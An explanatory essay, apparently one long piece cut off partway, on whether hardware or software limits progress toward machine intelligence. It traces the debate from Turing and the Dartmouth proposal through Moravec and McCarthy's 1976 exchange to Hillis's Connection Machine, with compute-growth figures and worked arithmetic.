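# Hardware or software: which limits machine intelligence, and whether hardware engineers or computer scientists expect it sooner

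## The two questions and the terms they need

Machine intelligence means a computer system that does most intellectual work about as well as people do. Since the 1970s, people who forecast its arrival have disagreed about what is missing. Some think computers are too slow, and that the programs will follow once the hardware is fast enough. Others think nobody knows what to program, however fast the machine. A common belief is that hardware engineers, who watch their machines get faster every few years, expect machine intelligence soon, while computer scientists, who would have to write the programs, expect it late or never.

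That belief mixes the question of which profession expects machine intelligence sooner with the question of whether hardware or software limits progress towards it. Someone could answer either one correctly and still get the other wrong.

We cannot infer a forecaster's date for machine intelligence from her view of what limits it, or her view from her date. An engineer who is sure that hardware is the limit will predict an early date if she expects chips to keep improving at their present rate, and a late one if she expects them to stall as transistors approach the size of atoms. A computer scientist who thinks that only software is missing may expect the right idea next year, or he may think that the field needs several ideas that nobody has had yet.

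The reverse inference, from who expects machine intelligence sooner to what limits it, is no safer. If hardware engineers are more optimistic, they may be right because they know how fast the limiting input is growing, or wrong because they underestimate work that other people do. Surveys can establish what each profession expects, but finding out what limits progress requires evidence about machines and programs. A forecaster may also be predicting something narrower than machine intelligence, such as the year a computer will match the brain's raw speed. That date is a forecast of machine intelligence only if we assume that software will be ready by then.

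### Hardware and software

Hardware is the physical capacity to compute. It includes the speed of processors, the size and speed of memory, the communication between chips, and the number of chips a buyer can afford. A processor does no useful work while it waits for data, so memory and communication matter too, although processor speed gets most of the attention. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI and its inputs, estimated in November 2026 that capacity for "agentic inference" (running AI models that carry out tasks in many steps) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Its index of agentic capacity takes account of memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed.

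Software is the algorithms, model designs, training methods and programs that determine what the hardware computes. In modern AI, people write a training program that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well. Those numbers are software too, so people do not write most of the software line by line. Training data does not fit neatly into either hardware or software, and it can be scarce even when hardware and good methods are plentiful.

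Hardware and software are easy to distinguish in an ordinary computer, because one can copy a program from one machine to another, but they are much harder to distinguish in a brain. Laydevant, Wright and colleagues (2023) argue that human brains and bodies are not hardware running software, because in them "the hardware is the software". Anyone who estimates how much computer hardware would match a brain has to assume that the brain's hardware and software can be separated.

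### Units of computing power

The older forecasts give computer speed in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). An instruction is one elementary step of a program, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. The VAX-11/780, a minicomputer that appeared in 1977, ran at about 1 MIPS and became a common standard for comparison. The measure is rough because one instruction may do more work on one design than on another, and real programs often run well below a machine's peak rate.

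Work on AI now measures computation in FLOP. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on real numbers in the format that computers use to store them. The European Union's AI Act counts "any mathematical operation or assignment" on such numbers. A FLOP is an amount of work, while FLOP/s (FLOP per second) is a rate. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s does about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP in a day, and ten thousand of them running at full speed for 100 days would do about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Epoch AI puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) at 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, that of GPT-4 (2023) at 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and that of xAI's Grok 4 (2025) at 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. No fixed rate converts MIPS into FLOP/s, because many instructions involve no arithmetic on real numbers.

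Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip, the tiny switches that make up its circuits, doubles about every two years. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, expected as many as 65,000 components on a chip by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, that figure assumed a doubling every 12 months, and Moore slowed the projected pace to two years in 1975. The revision matters for long forecasts because ten years of annual doubling multiply the count by about 1,000, compared with 32 at the slower pace.

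Strictly, Moore's law concerns transistor counts. Intel's *Press Kit* adds that the doubling comes with little rise in cost, and many writers use the term loosely for any fall in the price of computing. For AI chips, the two differ. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that performance per dollar has doubled roughly every two and a half years since the early 2010s, and it credits better chip architecture and less precise arithmetic as well as denser transistors. Halving the bits used for each number roughly doubles a chip's speed, but the usual formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which leaves little to gain. This improvement took both hardware and software work, because chip designers had to support the shorter formats and AI developers had to learn to train models with them.

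### Better chips and more money

The computing power available to AI can grow because chips improve or because people spend more on them. Forecasters often combine the two into one growth rate, although chip improvement and spending have different causes and will not necessarily slow down at the same time.

The price of a chip is a poor guide to either. Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2022, the H100, cost six times as much as its P100 of 2016, but Epoch AI estimates that it performs 17 times as much computation per dollar. Together, these figures imply about 100 times as much computation per chip. A buyer who spent the same amount in both years would have got 17 times as much computation from the better chips, and could have got more only by spending more.

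Epoch AI's quarterly data on chip sales allow the same separation for the whole market. From the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, average performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold. Total spending on the chips in the table rose about 16-fold, from about $3.8 billion to about $60 billion a quarter in constant 2025 dollars. Together, these increases gave buyers about 40 times as much computing power in the later quarter. That is a little over five doublings, four from higher spending and a little over one from better performance per dollar.

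"Better value" depends on pricing and the mix of chips as well as engineering. Nvidia's prices include a high profit margin, whereas Epoch values Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, so a change in margins or in the mix of chips would move the average without any chip getting faster. The choice of chips also appears to affect trends in the largest machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of the ten leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year, about equally from more chips and from faster ones. Their performance per chip rose 1.6-fold a year, compared with 1.28- to 1.38-fold for AI chips in general, probably because their owners mostly buy the leading chips.

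Developers can also increase the computation in a single training run by letting it run longer. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. It expects runs of more than about nine months to be uneconomic, a limit that developers would reach around 2027 on the current trend. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that, with all sources of growth combined, training computation for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year.

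A forecaster who extrapolates only from chip improvement will predict too little computing power while budgets are growing, and one who extrapolates from total computing power will predict too much if investors lose patience. A chip engineer has special knowledge of how chips improve, but not of how much money companies will be willing to spend.

### Binding constraints

The binding constraint on progress is the input whose increase would speed progress most, given the current amounts of the others. Identifying it depends on how the inputs combine, as two toy cases show. Suppose hardware is at 4 units and software is at 10. Progress equals the smaller of the two numbers in the first case and their product in the second.

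| | Hardware | Software | Progress if it equals the smaller input | Progress if it equals the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| Double the software | 4 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| Double the hardware | 8 | 10 | 8 | 80 |
| Triple the hardware | 12 | 10 | 10 | 120 |

When progress equals the smaller input, hardware is the binding constraint at the start, and extra software is wasted. If hardware triples, progress rises only to 10, because software becomes the constraint. When progress equals the product, doubling either input doubles progress, so the useful question is which input is cheaper to double.

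AI chip manufacturing is close to the smaller-input case. It depends on several steps at different companies, and output grows only as fast as the slowest step. Epoch AI judges that high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory in the same package as the processor, was perhaps the tightest limit in late 2025. More chip designers would not have relieved that shortage.

In the product case, the input that has driven progress may not be the one that would now help most. An input's elasticity is the percentage change in output that follows from a one per cent change in that input while the others stay fixed. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) models AI research as the joint product of computing power and research labour, with elasticities of 0.2 and 0.8 respectively. Doubling the labour would then raise output by about 74 per cent, and doubling the computing power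 by about 15 per cent. The paper also presents its model as support for the idea that Moore's law has been the main driver of progress in AI. This is consistent with the low elasticity of computing power, because a thousandfold increase in computing power still raises output about fourfold, far more than doubling the labour does.

Real research probably lies between the toy cases. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the possibility of a bottleneck depend on how complementary the inputs are, meaning how much each needs the others to be useful. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains that if computing power and research labour are strict complements, even unlimited labour runs into a ceiling while computing power stays fixed, but that there is no ceiling if they combine as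 a product. A standard formula with one adjustable number for substitution covers both cases and those between them.

The constraint can also shift from one input to another. Cunningham and colleagues point out that elasticities may fall over time as some other input runs short. Their candidates for that input include human labour, data, and computing power for training, experiments and running the models.

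The limiting constraint can also differ between tasks. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the largest models for robotic manipulation, such as folding laundry, typically train with about 1 per cent of the computation used by leading AI models in other fields. Many of these robot models come from laboratories that also build the much larger models, so a lack of chips is an unlikely explanation. Epoch suspects that the causes are a shortage of robotics data and limits in the robots themselves. It expects that progress could speed up if those limits ease, since the computing power already exists. The same companies use all the chips they can get for models that write text.

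### The two positions

The hardware position is that the growth of computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive, as Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Power and Presence* (Moravec 1998). Most human competence is unconscious, and in an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson (Hanson and Moravec 1998), Moravec argued that the founders of AI research had made "a giant mistake" in trying to reach full intelligence by copying conscious thought alone. He thought the unconscious part needs trillions of operations per second and a vast store of accumulated knowledge. On a machine that is far too small, even the correct program would fail, and its author might conclude that the idea was bad. Researchers also learn what works by running experiments, which use computing power, so on this view hardware limits the discovery of software as well as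 its use.

The position needs to specify whose hardware it means. Hanson asked whether progress follows the speed of the typical researcher's computer. If it does, he observed, giving supercomputers to a few researchers and dismissing the rest would speed up the field.

The argument for software as the limit is that faster hardware lets a program do more of what it already does but cannot supply a method it lacks. For example, a program that plans by trying every sequence of actions, with ten options at each step, can search six steps ahead if it can examine a million sequences. On a machine a thousand times faster, which would take about 20 years to reach if speed doubled every two years, it could search nine steps ahead. But a method that reliably narrowed the ten options to two would let it search about 20 steps ahead on the original machine. If the missing part of intelligence resembles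 that method, today's computers may already be fast enough, and without it faster computers will mostly fail in the same ways, but sooner.

Both sides can accept that machine intelligence needs both hardware and software. They disagree about whether better hardware leads to better software. Those who hold the hardware position expect people with fast, cheap machines to find the missing methods soon, largely by trial and error. Those who hold the software position see no reason why the methods should keep pace with the hardware.

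## Whether existing computers were fast enough, 1950–1976

### Turing's estimate

The British mathematician Alan Turing thought software was the limit. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he asked what a computer would need in order to do well at his imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Doing well at this game is a narrower goal than machine intelligence, although Turing hoped machines would eventually compete with people in every purely intellectual field. He wrote that "the problem is mainly one of programming", and he expected engineers to make whatever hardware advances were still needed.

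Most of Turing's hardware figures concern memory. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ran from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> binary digits, and he favoured the low end. He believed that the brain uses most of its store for visual impressions and very little for the higher kinds of thinking, so he would have been surprised if playing the imitation game needed more than 10<sup>9</sup> digits, half the capacity he gave for the eleventh edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica. Engineers could already build a store of 10<sup>7</sup> digits, so on his estimate memory had to grow a hundredfold.

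Turing thought that computers probably did not need to be faster. The parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do, and he counted this as a margin of safety. But he was comparing one component with one cell. A brain has billions of cells working at once, while the computers of the time carried out one instruction after another. A machine that does in sequence what a million cells do together takes a thousand times as long, even if each of its steps is a thousand times faster than theirs.

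Turing then estimated the programming time. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. His arithmetic is right, since sixty people writing 1,000 digits a day produce about 1.1 × 10<sup>9</sup> digits in fifty years, or 0.9 × 10<sup>9</sup> if they work 300 days a year. The estimate covers filling the whole store by hand but leaves out any time spent working out what to write.

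Turing wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped the child program would be small. Experimenters would teach one machine, see how well it learned, then change the design and try again. This would work much like evolution but faster, because a person can trace the cause of a weakness. The plan needs less programming than the sixty-worker plan but depends more on fast hardware, since each new design has to be taught separately. Turing assumed that the teaching would take about as much work as a human child's education, so on a machine much slower than a brain it would take far longer than a childhood.

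### The founders of AI research

The organisers of the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, where AI research got its name, agreed with Turing that the main limit was programming. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) accepted that computers might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. But they called the major obstacle "not lack of machine capacity, but our inability to write programs" that took full advantage of it. One of the four proposers, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, was jointly responsible for designing the IBM 701 computer, so at least one hardware designer endorsed this view.

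Marvin Minsky went further at a 1961 panel discussion quoted in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016). He doubted that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but he thought it possible. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times as fast as a 704.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and another of the Dartmouth proposers, was more cautious on the same panel. He said that computers mostly do one small operation at a time, whereas a large fraction of the brain's neurons are active at any moment. Turing's margin of safety ignores this difference. Shannon suspected that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer. But he thought that if researchers could solve the theoretical problem of how to design such a machine within a few years, the components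 to build it would probably be ready.

### Moravec's estimate of the shortfall

Hans Moravec disagreed after trying to make a computer see. He was a student of John McCarthy's at Stanford in the early 1970s, when the laboratory's PDP-10 computer could not keep up with even simple vision in real time. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that AI researchers had by then worked with machines of about 1 MIPS for twenty years. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, an essay dated 12 May 1976, Moravec (1976) tried to calculate how much more computing power they needed.

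Moravec began with the nerve cells near the retina, which biologists understood better than the rest of the visual system. These cells perform simple operations on each small patch of the image, such as detecting an edge or a movement. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he took the image to have a million pixels. He treated one thin layer of cells as performing one operation on the whole image. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as such a layer, which suggested a thousand operations per image. The eye can process about ten images a second, which gives 10,000 operations on million-pixel images every second.

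A carefully hand-written program on the PDP-10 needed at least 10 seconds to perform one such operation on an image of 256 by 256 pixels. A million-pixel image, sixteen times as large, would take 160 seconds. The eye performs 10,000 such operations a second, so the machine was too slow by a factor of 1.6 million. Moravec then granted that a general-purpose computer could skip operations that parts of the picture did not need, and cut the factor to 100,000.

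The weakest step is the figure of a thousand layers, which assumes that the whole visual cortex computes as intensively as the retina. Like any estimate of missing hardware, the result also depends on an assumption about software. By Moravec's estimate, the same operations in interpreted Lisp, which is convenient but slow, would have needed 10 to 100 times as many PDP-10s. Special circuits made from the same components would have needed far fewer of them.

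Moravec also estimated the shortfall for the whole brain, by a different method. He measured computing power by how many states a machine could move to next and how quickly. With N equally likely next states and a time t for each step, the power is log<sub>2</sub>(N)/t bits per second. In a microsecond the PDP-10 could carry out any of 2<sup>5</sup> instructions, using any of 2<sup>4</sup> registers and 2<sup>18</sup> memory locations. It therefore had 2<sup>27</sup> possible next states and a power of at most 27 million bits per second. He assumed the brain had 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off once a millisecond, which gives 40 trillion bits per second, about 1.5 million times the PDP-10's maximum.

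The two estimates agree less well than they seem to, because the factor of 1.6 million covers vision alone, while the factor of 1.5 million covers the entire brain. They are consistent only after Moravec reduces the first factor to 100,000, which makes vision a little under a tenth of the total. The second method also measures how varied a machine's behaviour could be, not how much useful work it does. A brain whose neurons often fire together would score much lower on this measure.

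Moravec expected cheaper electronics to close the gap in about ten years. The price of an electronic function had fallen tenfold every five years, and he expected mass-produced microprocessors to cut it a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that. In 1976 a million dollars would buy about a thousand small computers, each somewhat weaker than a PDP-10. On his forecast, it would buy the equivalent of a million of them by 1986.

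About half of the essay is about how to connect and program the small computers so that they could work together as one fast computer. Moravec described a network through which any processor could send a message to any other, at a cost per processor that grew slowly as the system expanded. He also sketched versions of the languages Lisp and Algol that could split a program among thousands of processors, but he admitted that these software plans were only partly worked out. He meant the machine to be used for developing the missing programs, which he did not claim to have.

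### Powered flight and scarce computing

Moravec compared AI with early aviation. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible, just as animals show that intelligence is possible. Inventors without a powerful enough engine, such as Samuel Langley with his steam-powered aircraft, found flight "heartbreakingly difficult". With enough power, Moravec wrote, even a roof shingle will fly. Engineers then learned aerodynamics by flying poor aeroplanes and improving them. Designing the best aeroplane from first principles would have taken longer.

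The analogy is about how hard the work is and how long it takes, since weak engines made flight difficult but not impossible. It also depends on AI researchers already having their shingle, a crude design that would work if the machine were powerful enough. Moravec believed they had one. He wrote that "there are known brute force solutions to most AI problems", meaning methods that succeed through sheer quantity of computation, and that existing machines were too slow to run them.

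He claimed that this shortage misdirected research because people who could not run methods that needed a lot of computing power spent their time looking for ones that needed less, "even where there is no evidence that they exist". With faster machines, they could run competing schemes, compare the results and improve on the best. They could also use compilers that took longer to translate a programmer's text but produced more efficient machine instructions, and the improved programs would speed up the next round of work.

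Moravec thought his colleagues had stopped talking about the shortage partly because they feared AI would look impractical and lose its funding. He also blamed snobbery, saying that influential figures wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, where the hard part is discovering the laws and the engineering afterwards is trivial. He was a student guessing at his seniors' motives, and he named nobody.

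Moravec's history of the field could support either side. He wrote that computers had improved tenfold every five years since the early days of AI, while results had been "embarrassingly sparse". Someone who thinks ideas are missing would expect that, but Moravec explained it by saying that the gap in computing power was still enormous. According to his later account, the machines that AI researchers actually used had barely become faster. If so, the period did not test what faster machines would do.

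### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI project, answered in short notes filed on 29 May 1976, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. He thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if people programmed them well enough. He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time could produce either, even with a billion times the existing processing power, which was a thousand times what Moravec thought necessary. But he granted that "the shortest path to artificial intelligence may well include the million-fold increase" that Moravec proposed.

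McCarthy's views are consistent, because extra speed can save time even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient for machine intelligence. Moravec mostly claimed that it would save time. He had called the search for methods that need little computing power honourable and slow, but not hopeless.

McCarthy gave no direct argument that existing computers were fast enough, but one of his other objections lends the idea some support. Moravec had pointed to the nervous systems of animals, and McCarthy replied that evolution cannot reach every design that an engineer can. If so, a well-designed program might need much less computation than a brain. Moravec's essay partly answers this by arguing that nervous tissue needs a lot of energy, so evolution should have removed waste, and that the small circuits biologists had mapped looked efficient. But even an efficient arrangement of neurons may be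 a poor guide to how much computation a program needs.

McCarthy thought a lack of ideas was holding AI back. In a 1977 article that Muehlhauser cites, he said that further work would require conceptual breakthroughs, and he asked for "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. He expected this to take between five and 500 years. The range is so wide because nobody can predict when an idea will arrive by extrapolating a trend, the way Moravec did with transistor prices.

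Three decades later, McCarthy (2007) still held this view, writing in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that the computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He argued that when a program needs a great deal of computation to match people, its designers do not understand how to do the task efficiently. His example was chess, where he thought IBM's Deep Blue made up for a missing method by doing many millions of times as much computation.

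This argument assumes that an efficient method exists, which Moravec had questioned in 1976. Human chess players consciously consider few moves, but this does not show that their method is efficient. If Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power is even roughly right, they may do a vast amount of computation unconsciously.

### The slow-program objection

McCarthy's best objection uses Moravec's own figures. If a vision program lacks only speed, it should already work, but slowly. Fully processing one image with a thousand operations at 160 seconds each would take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and he expected the run to take 32,000 seconds, or about 9 hours, on the KL-10, a newer model of the PDP-10, so a researcher could run it overnight.

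The objection is even stronger than McCarthy made it. Moravec allowed for skipping unnecessary operations, which reduced his shortfall by a factor of 16. The same allowance would reduce the run on the older machine to 10,000 seconds, less than three hours. Memory would not have prevented the experiment either. A million-pixel image at eight bits per pixel takes up 8 million bits, while the PDP-10's main memory held about 9.4 million, and by Moravec's figures its disk could deliver another image in little more than a second.

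This could not be done because Moravec could count the thousand operations but not list them. He named a few that biologists had found near the retina, and he assumed that the later layers produced more and more abstract descriptions of the scene. That assumption was too vague to turn into a program, even a slow one. McCarthy was therefore justified, at least for vision, in calling the claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false".

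The Dartmouth proposal helps explain why vision differs from a puzzle. McCarthy and colleagues had noted that a machine can solve a problem by trying every possible answer if it can test whether an answer is right. A program can check a mathematical proof, but in 1976 nobody had a mechanical test for whether a description of a photograph was correct. Moravec still kept the sentence about brute force in a later version of the essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978).

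The objection doesn't affect his argument about experiments, which concerns how researchers find the right operations in the first place. Forty-four hours is a tolerable wait for a program that works, but someone looking for that program has to run many that fail. She might, for example, want to compare 1,000 schemes on ten images each, with every scheme needing as much computation as Moravec estimated for the eye.

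| Machine | One image | 1,000 schemes on ten images each |
|---|---|---|
| PDP-10 (the older KA-10 model) | 44 hours | 51 years |
| KL-10 | 9 hours | 10 years |
| Largest scientific computers, about 100 times the KA-10's speed | 27 minutes | 6 months |
| A machine as fast as the eye | 0.1 seconds | 17 minutes |

These figures assume she has the whole machine to herself, whereas Moravec estimated that sharing it left each user with about a tenth of its power. But she could use smaller images and drop the worst schemes early. With images of 256 by 256 pixels, the comparison would take about eight months on a KL-10. So researchers in 1976 could have searched for a vision program by experiment, but tried only a small fraction of what a faster machine would allow.

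Part of the shortage was due to budgets. According to Moravec, the largest scientific computers cost around $10 million, while a KA-10 had cost about $500,000 new. Physicists and chemists were already using the larger machines heavily. An AI laboratory with the same money could have shortened the search a hundredfold without waiting for better chips, although it would still have needed schemes worth comparing.

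The wait becomes far longer if the program has to learn to see, as Turing's child machine would have had to. Even with Moravec's lower estimate of the shortfall, a factor of 100,000, a PDP-10 would need 100,000 years to process the images an eye takes in over one year. McCarthy's objection applies to anyone who claims to have a finished vision program that is merely slow, but not to a method that produces such a program only after long training, because nobody in 1976 could have waited to see whether the training succeeded.

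## The charge that computer science neglects hardware, 1977–1993

Moravec and McCarthy disagreed about how much computing power AI needed. From 1977, several chip and computer designers complained instead that computer scientists relied on a theory of computation that ignored the main costs of a real machine. If the complaint was right, AI researchers were short of computing power partly because designers kept building the wrong sort of computer, and a better design could help before chips got much cheaper.

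### Expensive wires

The complaint began when microchips reversed the relative costs of switches and wires. Early computers used vacuum tubes as switches. Tubes were expensive, fragile and hot, while wires were cheap and reliable, so a good design had few tubes, and theorists judged a circuit by how much switching it needed. On a microchip, transistors are tiny and almost free, but the conducting paths between them take up most of the surface, and signals spend most of their time travelling along these paths. Sutherland and Mead (1977), in *Microelectronics and Computer Science*, argued that a theory that counts switching operations therefore measures the cheap part of the machine. Ivan Sutherland was a pioneer of computer graphics and Carver Mead a chip designer, both at the California Institute of Technology. Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Cheap transistors, expensive wires* reports that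 Sutherland was still saying decades later that the old costs shaped how people think about computers.

In *A Complexity Theory for VLSI*, Thompson (1979) gave a geometric reason why wires matter more as chips grow. (VLSI, or very large-scale integration, means putting a very large number of transistors on one chip.) A small transistor fits in a square one wire-width across. A chip 1,000 wire-widths on a side has room for a million transistors, but only 1,000 signals can cross its middle at once. If the side doubles, the chip can hold four times as many transistors but carry only twice as many signals across the middle.

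Thompson used this to find a limit for any chip that sorts N numbers. Imagine cutting the chip in two so that each half holds half the inputs. To finish the sort, about H bits of information must cross the cut, where H grows in proportion to N log N. If w wires cross the cut and each carries one bit per unit of time, the time T is at least H/w. Thompson also proved that a chip that needs at least w wires across every such cut has an area A of at least w²/4. When we multiply the area by the square of the time, w cancels:

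A × T² ≥ (w²/4) × (H/w)² = H²/4

A designer whose chip is already at this limit must make it four times as large to halve the time, even if she has transistors to spare.

Thompson thought that counting components had been good enough for earlier theorists. In a computer made of separate circuit boards, a signal leaving one board can reach the farthest board as easily as the nearest, and wiring costs rose with the number of components. He wrote his thesis in Carnegie Mellon's computer science department, and Mead was one of his examiners. By 1979, then, at least some computer scientists had a theory that accounted for wires, although Thompson (1983), in *On the Energy-Time-Area Cost of a Memory Access*, still described the number of gates and the speed as the two traditional measures of a circuit.

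### Hillis and the missing distance

Daniel Hillis, a graduate student at MIT's AI Laboratory, made a broader complaint in *New Computer Architectures and Their Relationship to Physics*, an article he submitted in May 1981 with the subtitle "Why Computer Science Is No Good". He argued that computer scientists' abstract models left out details that mattered.

Hillis's main example was distance. In physics, events usually affect each other less the farther apart they are, so an astronomer can study Jupiter's moons without keeping track of Mercury. The theoretical model of a computer has no distance, so a program can reach any memory location as easily as any other. Hillis traced this to an idealised wire that delivers data instantly to any number of places and takes up no room or power. A real wire takes up space and needs more power the more inputs it feeds. There is no room to connect every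 component to every other, so most wires have to be short. Engineers could ignore this when they were wiring a few hundred vacuum tubes, but not hundreds of millions of components.

Hillis thought that AI suffered from this because its programs had to search large stores of knowledge. A typical program held a few hundred facts and took minutes to make decisions that were needed in seconds. He wanted programs to hold a few million facts and estimated that they would then take years. His estimate assumes that search time grows faster than the number of facts. If it grew only in proportion, a program that took five minutes with 300 facts would take about five weeks with 3 million. Even then, an answer in three seconds would require a machine a million times as fast.

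No single processor could provide that. A signal needs about a nanosecond to travel between opposite corners of a computer that fits inside a six-inch cube. Hillis calculated that a machine working at that pace would be less than a hundred times as fast as existing ones. He therefore proposed using about a million small processors at once, each with its own memory.

In his doctoral thesis, *The Connection Machine*, Hillis (1985) also argued that computers wasted most of their silicon. He estimated that a large computer had a billion transistors, each able to switch a billion times a second, for a maximum of 10<sup>18</sup> switching events a second. A brain with 10 billion neurons, each switching up to a thousand times a second, performs at most 10<sup>13</sup>. On these figures the computer should be 100,000 times as powerful as the brain (Hillis miscalculated this as 10,000). He attributed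 part of the gap between this figure and computers' actual performance to idle silicon. Designers had separated processor from memory when the two used different components, and they kept them separate after both were made of silicon. The processor occupied 2 or 3 per cent of the silicon, and almost all the rest was idle at any given moment. Hillis estimated that the actual number of switching events was less than a tenth of one per cent of the maximum.

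But 0.1 per cent of 10<sup>18</sup> is 10<sup>15</sup>, a hundred times Hillis's figure for the brain. Unless the real share was far smaller, idle silicon cannot explain why a computer was so much worse than a person at describing a picture. Either a neuron does much more than a transistor each time it switches, or the programs were at fault. Hillis accepted that programs were part of the problem, since nobody fully understood "the algorithms of thinking".

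### The case for ignoring the machine

Computer scientists had a good reason to ignore the details of machines. In 1936 Turing had described a single machine that can carry out the computation of any other machine of its type, given a description of that machine. In practice, any general-purpose computer with enough memory can run any program. A programmer can write in a language such as Fortran or Lisp, and a compiler can translate the program for each new computer. Software that took years to write can then run on several generations of hardware, faster on each one, without anyone having to rethink it.

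Hillis did not dispute this. He distinguished a general theory of all possible computers, which includes Turing's work, from a model of one particular kind of computer, and he was complaining about such models.

Turing's result does not cover speed, energy or cost. In an example from Hillis's thesis, a program averages the four neighbours of every point in a million-point image. A single processor needs about 4 million additions, one after another. A machine with one processor for each point, linked to its neighbours, needs four steps, because all the processors add at the same time. Both machines produce the same picture, so they are equivalent in a theory of what computers can compute. McCarthy's objection to Moravec, that a program which needs a fast computer should also run slowly on a slow one, relies on Turing's result too. The result guarantees that the slow run would finish, but sets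 no limit on how long it would take.

Theorists who study running time do count steps, but in their standard model a program can reach any memory location in one step. Chazelle and Monier, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon, proposed a model in which a signal's travel time grows at least in proportion to distance. They meant it to apply to any technology, so theorists can account for distance without tying their theory to one generation of machines. This answers much of Hillis's complaint.

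### Lisp machines and the Fifth Generation

Meanwhile, several groups built computers for AI. In the 1970s all the researchers at MIT's AI Laboratory shared one PDP-10, as Hillis recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of William Daniel (Danny) Hillis II* (2008). Richard Greenblatt and Tom Knight, who worked there, wanted each researcher to have a computer designed to run Lisp, the main language of American AI research. In Lisp, whether a value is a number, a list or something else may not be known until the program runs, so an ordinary processor needs many instructions to check. A Lisp machine stored a few extra bits with each value to mark its type, and special circuits checked them while the processor did the arithmetic.

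Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. began selling such computers in the early 1980s, and Xerox and Texas Instruments followed. A Symbolics machine cost around $100,000. The market collapsed in 1987, because ordinary workstations could by then run Lisp about as well for much less. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year, and Symbolics shrank and then failed in the 1990s. Their failure is weak evidence about whether AI needed more computing power, since their customers left for cheaper computers of similar speed.

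In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the more ambitious Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that would reason from stored knowledge and converse in ordinary language. Its engineers chose logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the machine works out what follows from them. They measured speed in logical inferences per second (LIPS), where one inference is roughly one application of a rule. Their target was 100 million to 1 billion LIPS, when conventional computers reached 10,000 to 100,000.

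The Japanese government spent about $400 million on the project. By 1992 its largest parallel machines had reached roughly 100 million LIPS, the bottom of the target range. But they could not converse or reason as the planners had hoped, and companies showed little interest in them. The ministry offered the software free to anyone.

Here engineers met a hardware target but the expected abilities did not follow, which gives some support to the view that software was the limit. Moravec could still reply that the machines were too slow. The planners assumed that one inference takes 100 to 1,000 ordinary instructions, so 100 million LIPS is about 10,000 to 100,000 MIPS, well below Moravec's 1976 estimate for a whole brain.

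### The Connection Machine

Hillis designed his computer to search networks of linked facts. If one processor stands for "apple" and another for "red", a program can find the colour of an apple by passing a message between them, and millions of other processors can pass messages at the same time. In his September 1981 memo, *The Connection Machine*, Hillis said he meant it to be fast at a few simple operations that mattered for AI, not to be a general-purpose computer.

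Many computer scientists doubted that so many processors could work together efficiently, and they cited a law named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a fraction s of a program has to run one step after another, n processors speed the program up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

which is never more than 1/s. With s at 1 per cent, even a million processors are less than 100 times as fast as one. Hillis recalled that he could not see what was wrong with the argument at the time. He trusted the example of the brain, which gets its results from slow components working together. The critics, he said, imagined giving each computer a different part of a program, so that the slowest part held up the rest. The Connection Machine instead gave each processor a different piece of data. Amdahl's law still applies to that arrangement, but s can be tiny when a program does the same thing to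 a million items.

Hillis and Sheryl Handler founded Thinking Machines in May 1983 to build the machine, and raised $16 million from private investors (Taubes, 1995, *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines*). DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, wanted weapons that could recognise targets and understand speech, and in 1984 it offered the company a $4.5 million contract. Thinking Machines announced its first model, the CM-1, in May 1985 at a price of $5 million.

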